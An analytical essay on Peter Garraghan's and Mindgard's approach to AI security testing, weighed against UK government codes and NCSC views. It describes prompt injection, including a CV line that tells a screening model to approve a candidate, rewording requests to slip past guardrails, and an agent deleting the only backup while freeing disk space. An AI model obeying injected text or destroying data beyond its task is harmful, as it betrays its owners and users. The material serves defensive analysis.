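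He also said, in ITSPmagazine's *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, recorded before a conference talk in June 2025, that every attack on AI he had seen had a precedent in ordinary security. He usually compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a box on a website, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. In prompt injection, someone gives a language model text containing instructions, and the model follows them against its owner's wishes.

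Garraghan thinks testers have to look for flaws in AI differently. In The Secure Developer's *Securing The Future Of AI With Dr. Peter Garraghan*, he said he had doubted early on that existing tools would work on neural networks, because the networks are opaque and "very, very random". Engineers can't make up for the unreadable weights with mathematical proof either. They sometimes prove that a program, such as satellite software, behaves correctly in every possible state, but a language model accepts too many combinations of words for that.

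"Opaque" is a better description than "random", because an image classifier normally gives the same label to the same picture every time. But a slightly different picture may get a different label, and nobody can predict which one from the model's numbers.

Also, only the model is opaque. The program around it is ordinary code, which a reviewer can read. Garraghan himself said that many companies run language models through a tool called Ollama with administrator rights, so an attacker can hide an operating-system command in a prompt and the machine will carry it out. A reviewer could find those rights in the settings without sending a prompt.

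The remaining way to test the model itself is to run the system and attack it. Garraghan described how a tester might start by asking an application what it does. If it replies that it can look up orders and send emails, the tester can infer that there is probably a database behind it. The reply "I won't do that" suggests that the system recognised the request, while "I don't understand" suggests that it didn't. The tester can then reword the request so that the guardrail doesn't recognise it.

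Garraghan thinks the right tests depend on how an AI system is used. He doesn't care if someone spends an hour getting a company's internal chatbot to insult them, but he would care about a public chatbot that discusses health records with vulnerable people. He therefore wants companies to decide first who might attack, what they could gain and how much testing the budget allows.

He compares a guardrail to a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious traffic to a website. Few security teams would rely on one alone. In his example, off-the-shelf filters would block nearly every generic attack on a candle shop's chatbot, but might let through a malicious link in a message about candles. In a 2025 study, his group also found ways past existing guardrails, and he said in Entrepreneur UK's *Is AI Security the Next Frontier in Tech?* that Mindgard had found flaws in Microsoft's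 AI filters.

His best argument for treating AI differently from other software is that it comes with features its users don't need. Programmers usually start with nothing and add one function at a time, checking the risks of each. A company that wants a program to write emails may install a language model that can also write songs, speak other languages and produce code. The company then has to restrict abilities it never asked for, and an attacker can use any it misses.

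In these interviews Garraghan talks more about how much to test than how often. Mindgard makes the case for continuous testing more clearly in a statement of its philosophy, arguing that models, uses and attack techniques keep changing. This is a good reason to test again after a change, as the PINCH results also suggested. Under the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developers should also run new security tests after every major update.

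Continuous testing goes further than that. It makes some sense even for a system that hasn't changed, because attackers may have learned a new technique since the last test. But Mindgard's statement gives no figures for how many more flaws continuous testing finds than, say, testing after each update and every month.

### Responsibility and trust

Garraghan told The Secure Developer that everyone in an organisation should be responsible for the security of AI, including developers, security teams and compliance staff. He has seen data scientists work with little security training and security teams regard AI as "slightly magic". He expects companies to form specialist AI security teams as their practices mature.

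If everyone is responsible, though, each person can assume that someone else ran the test. The government code is more practical because it lists the roles to which each principle mainly applies. For example, developers must test a system before they release it, and the organisation that deploys it must test it again before use.

Garraghan also thinks organisations trust AI too much. In Pursuit of Scrappiness' *Ep 194*, he said people entrust things to AI that they would never entrust to other software. In MES Computing's *Tackling Shadow AI*, he discussed the related problem of employees using AI tools without approval. He worries most that people treat AI as if it were human. When its replies include "please" and "thank you", they may forget to make the checks they would make on any other program.

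Some evidence suggests that companies neglect those checks. In a survey of 350 British businesses that used or were considering AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for it and another 13% were unsure, according to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The survey didn't measure trust directly, though, and some of the businesses without such practices said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive, which may be a sensible reason.

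### Updating old security or replacing it

By August 2026 Garraghan was saying that organisations need "a fundamentally different approach" to security. He had made a similar claim in 2023, before giving Maddyness advice in 2024 that seems to conflict with it. Just Entrepreneurs attributes to him a statement from the 2023 funding announcement that companies' past security "won't help guard their AI" against new threats.

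| Date | Occasion | Garraghan's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Seed funding | Past security "won't help guard their AI" | Lancaster University |
| February 2024 | Report to government | Many existing security principles apply | Garraghan |
| March 2024 | Interview | Keep existing processes and update them | Maddyness |
| August 2024 | Interview | AI needs its own versions of security tools | Robarts |
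| June 2025 | Interview before a talk | The risks are the same, but tools and training need updating | ITSPmagazine |
| October 2025 | New chief executive | "We need a new security foundation" | Mindgard |
| August 2026 | Series A funding | "A fundamentally different approach" | Lancaster University |

The three strongest claims of novelty all come from company announcements, so the audience seems to explain the difference better than a change of mind does.

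Most of the statements are compatible if the principles stay the same and the techniques change. For instance, security teams have long limited what a program can access, but writing persuasive messages about candles to test one is new. The 2023 statement is harder to reconcile with the rest. If existing security won't help, there is little point in updating it, yet Garraghan advised companies to do so about six months later.

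Even under the milder version of the argument, companies would have to buy new tools, several of which Mindgard sells. Garraghan told Robarts that they would need code scanners, attack detection and red-teaming made for neural networks.

Mindgard makes its strongest claim to novelty in its August 2026 funding announcement, where it describes its platform as the first to exploit a "newly discovered psycho-technical attack surface" in AI. An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. Mindgard doesn't define "psycho-technical" in the announcement, but in its philosophy statement it describes language models as non-human systems whose use of natural language gives attackers new ways to manipulate them, and it lists behavioural science among its methods. The term therefore probably means that attackers can use something like persuasion on a machine.

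That is a reasonable description of some attacks, but the announcement contains no evidence of a new discovery. Garraghan was already talking about "social engineering" of AI, or tricking it as a con artist tricks a person, while he was still chief executive. He also told ITSPmagazine that such an attack amounts to searching for an input that works, much as testers give ordinary programs random inputs. To show that psychology helps, Mindgard could compare persuasive prompts with an equal number of other variations on the same systems.

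### What a clean test result shows

Suppose an attack makes a chatbot reveal private data in 1% of attempts. By the formula used earlier for slow tasks, 100 independent attempts all fail about 37% of the time, and 300 all fail about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 independent attempts fail in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the attack works less than 1% of the time.

This may not be reassuring enough. If the attack works once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who automated 10,000 attempts a day would succeed once a day on average.

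These figures are also a best case, because they assume the attempts are independent and the tester is using the right attack. A tester who tries three hundred rewordings of one trick learns little about whether a different trick would work. Garraghan accepts that nobody can test every combination, and he calls the question of how much testing is enough an open problem.

A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, so it is much better evidence than a failed one. The tester has to start again after each update, so staying confident in a frequently updated product takes a lot of testing.

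### Weaknesses that no patch removes

David C of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) disagrees with the comparison Garraghan makes with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C called the comparison dangerous because the two problems are not equally likely to be solved.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV that tells a screening model to approve the candidate, and the model may follow it. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to ignore such lines or by marking the CV as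 data, but David C thinks they may never be able to rule it out.

Garraghan knows about this difference. He told both podcasts that language models mix instructions with data and that attempts to separate them had failed so far. But he plays down the difference by pointing out that SQL injection still happens all the time, although the industry claims to have solved it. David C says SQL injection is now rare on websites. Even if Garraghan is right about how common it is, a company that suffers SQL injection has failed to apply a known fix, and there may be no complete fix for prompt injection.

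The best reply on Garraghan's behalf is that testing is useful even when nobody can remove the weakness. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to limit the damage with ordinary code that doesn't rely on the model. For example, an assistant should have no more power than a stranger while it reads a stranger's email. A tester can check this by sending a malicious email and seeing whether the assistant can open private files or send money.

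This reply works, but it makes testing less central, because the designer's decision about what the assistant can do matters more than how many malicious emails the tester tries. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool, and more testing won't change that.

He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Mindgard uses uncomfortably similar language in its philosophy statement, where it promises technology to help organisations "stop attackers from breaching their AI", although it is referring to attacks in general.

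### Harm without an attacker

Garraghan's method starts by asking who might attack a system and why. But an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, can do damage without an attacker. An employee might ask an agent to free up disk space, and it might delete the only backup. A red team looking for ways to break in could easily miss this, because the request is harmless and the employee is entitled to make it.

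Treating AI as software suits this case better than focusing on attacks. Engineers have long tested software for accidents, for example by cutting the power halfway through a bank transfer. The DSIT code requires systems to withstand unexpected inputs and failures as well as attacks, and recommends checking logs for unexpected behaviour. To find the backup problem, testers would need to give the agent many ordinary tasks and check everything it changed, including things nobody had asked it to touch.

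Limits on access help whether an AI agent has misunderstood a request or an attacker has hijacked it. An agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them in either case. When a politician told Garraghan that he was terrified of AI controlling nuclear weapons, Garraghan answered that the military already has protocols for automated systems, and that nobody should give software that control.

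This helps less when the job requires the dangerous permission, as with an agent that manages backups. The tests also need limits, because an agent meant to attack a dummy system can damage a real one if someone has left the two connected.

### Flaws in commercial products

Mindgard cites its discoveries in well-known products as evidence for its method. On 17 March 2026, Mindgard (2026) counted more than 80 publicly reported vulnerabilities in the previous 90 days, in products that included OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Google's programming tool Antigravity. The announcement includes no response from those three companies, but it quotes the head of security at the code editor company Zed, who said that Zed had acted swiftly on Mindgard's reports and improved the editor's security.

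Mindgard had less success with Cursor, another AI programming tool. On 14 July 2026 it published *Cursor 0day*, about a flaw that it said nobody seemed interested in fixing.

The Zed case is decent evidence that this kind of research can make a product safer, particularly because the praise comes from the company that had to do the repairs. The total of 80 is less informative because it doesn't distinguish serious flaws from minor ones. It also doesn't support the claim by Mindgard (2025) that its runtime testing finds flaws that traditional tools miss. To test that claim, someone would have to use both on the same products and compare the results.

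### The recommendations to government

For Mindgard's 2024 review of AI security advice for the British government, Garraghan searched academic papers, company guidance and government documents published between January 2020 and 12 January 2024. He chose sources partly on his own judgement of their importance. He found 45 different recommendations in 67 publications. The recommendations included attacking one's own AI in a controlled environment, and older practices such as encrypting sensitive data and controlling access.

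Garraghan acknowledges in the review that little evidence lay behind this advice. He found only 23 reported attacks on AI systems in actual use, and fewer than 30% of them (at most six) were real incidents. The others were demonstrations by researchers. The reports recommended no remedy in 40% of cases, and someone had examined whether a remedy worked in only 7%. The main security frameworks also overlapped heavily and sometimes cited one another.

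The real incidents included two large frauds. In China, criminals fooled a facial recognition system with photographs they had bought and a fake camera feed. They then stole $77 million through false tax invoices. In California, a man used forged driving licences to get past an automated identity check and claim at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. These cases show that attacks on AI can be costly, but not that testing would have prevented them.

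The review had some influence on government policy but probably wasn't decisive. DSIT based its draft code of May 2024 mainly on guidelines that the NCSC had published the previous November. It used Mindgard's review to match the draft's principles to existing advice, and cited the review as evidence that security requirements were needed. It also commissioned a separate risk assessment and the business survey.

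The final code, published on 31 January 2025, supports Garraghan's position on testing. It requires developers to test every system they release and to rerun evaluations on any already released model they plan to use. It also recommends using independent security testers.

The government was less keen on his slogan. DSIT justified a separate code by saying that AI has "distinct differences to software", including the risk of instructions hidden in the material a model processes. But it also told readers to treat the code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software, which in practice is close to Garraghan's advice to keep existing security and add to it.

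Lancaster researchers Edward Austin, Nick Race and Tessa Wilkie carried out a larger review for the same department in 2026. They identified more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*. Garraghan is not an author, so the review is more independent of Mindgard than his own group's papers, although it comes from the university that supported the company.

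The paper identifies five subjects that have received too little research: the integrity of data, the infrastructure around AI systems, the risks to and from users, the origins of data and models, and the safe disposal of old models. This supports Mindgard's advice to examine whole systems instead of models alone. But runtime testing is a poor way to investigate several of these gaps. For example, questioning a chatbot is unlikely to reveal where its training data came from or whether an old copy of the model is still on a forgotten server.
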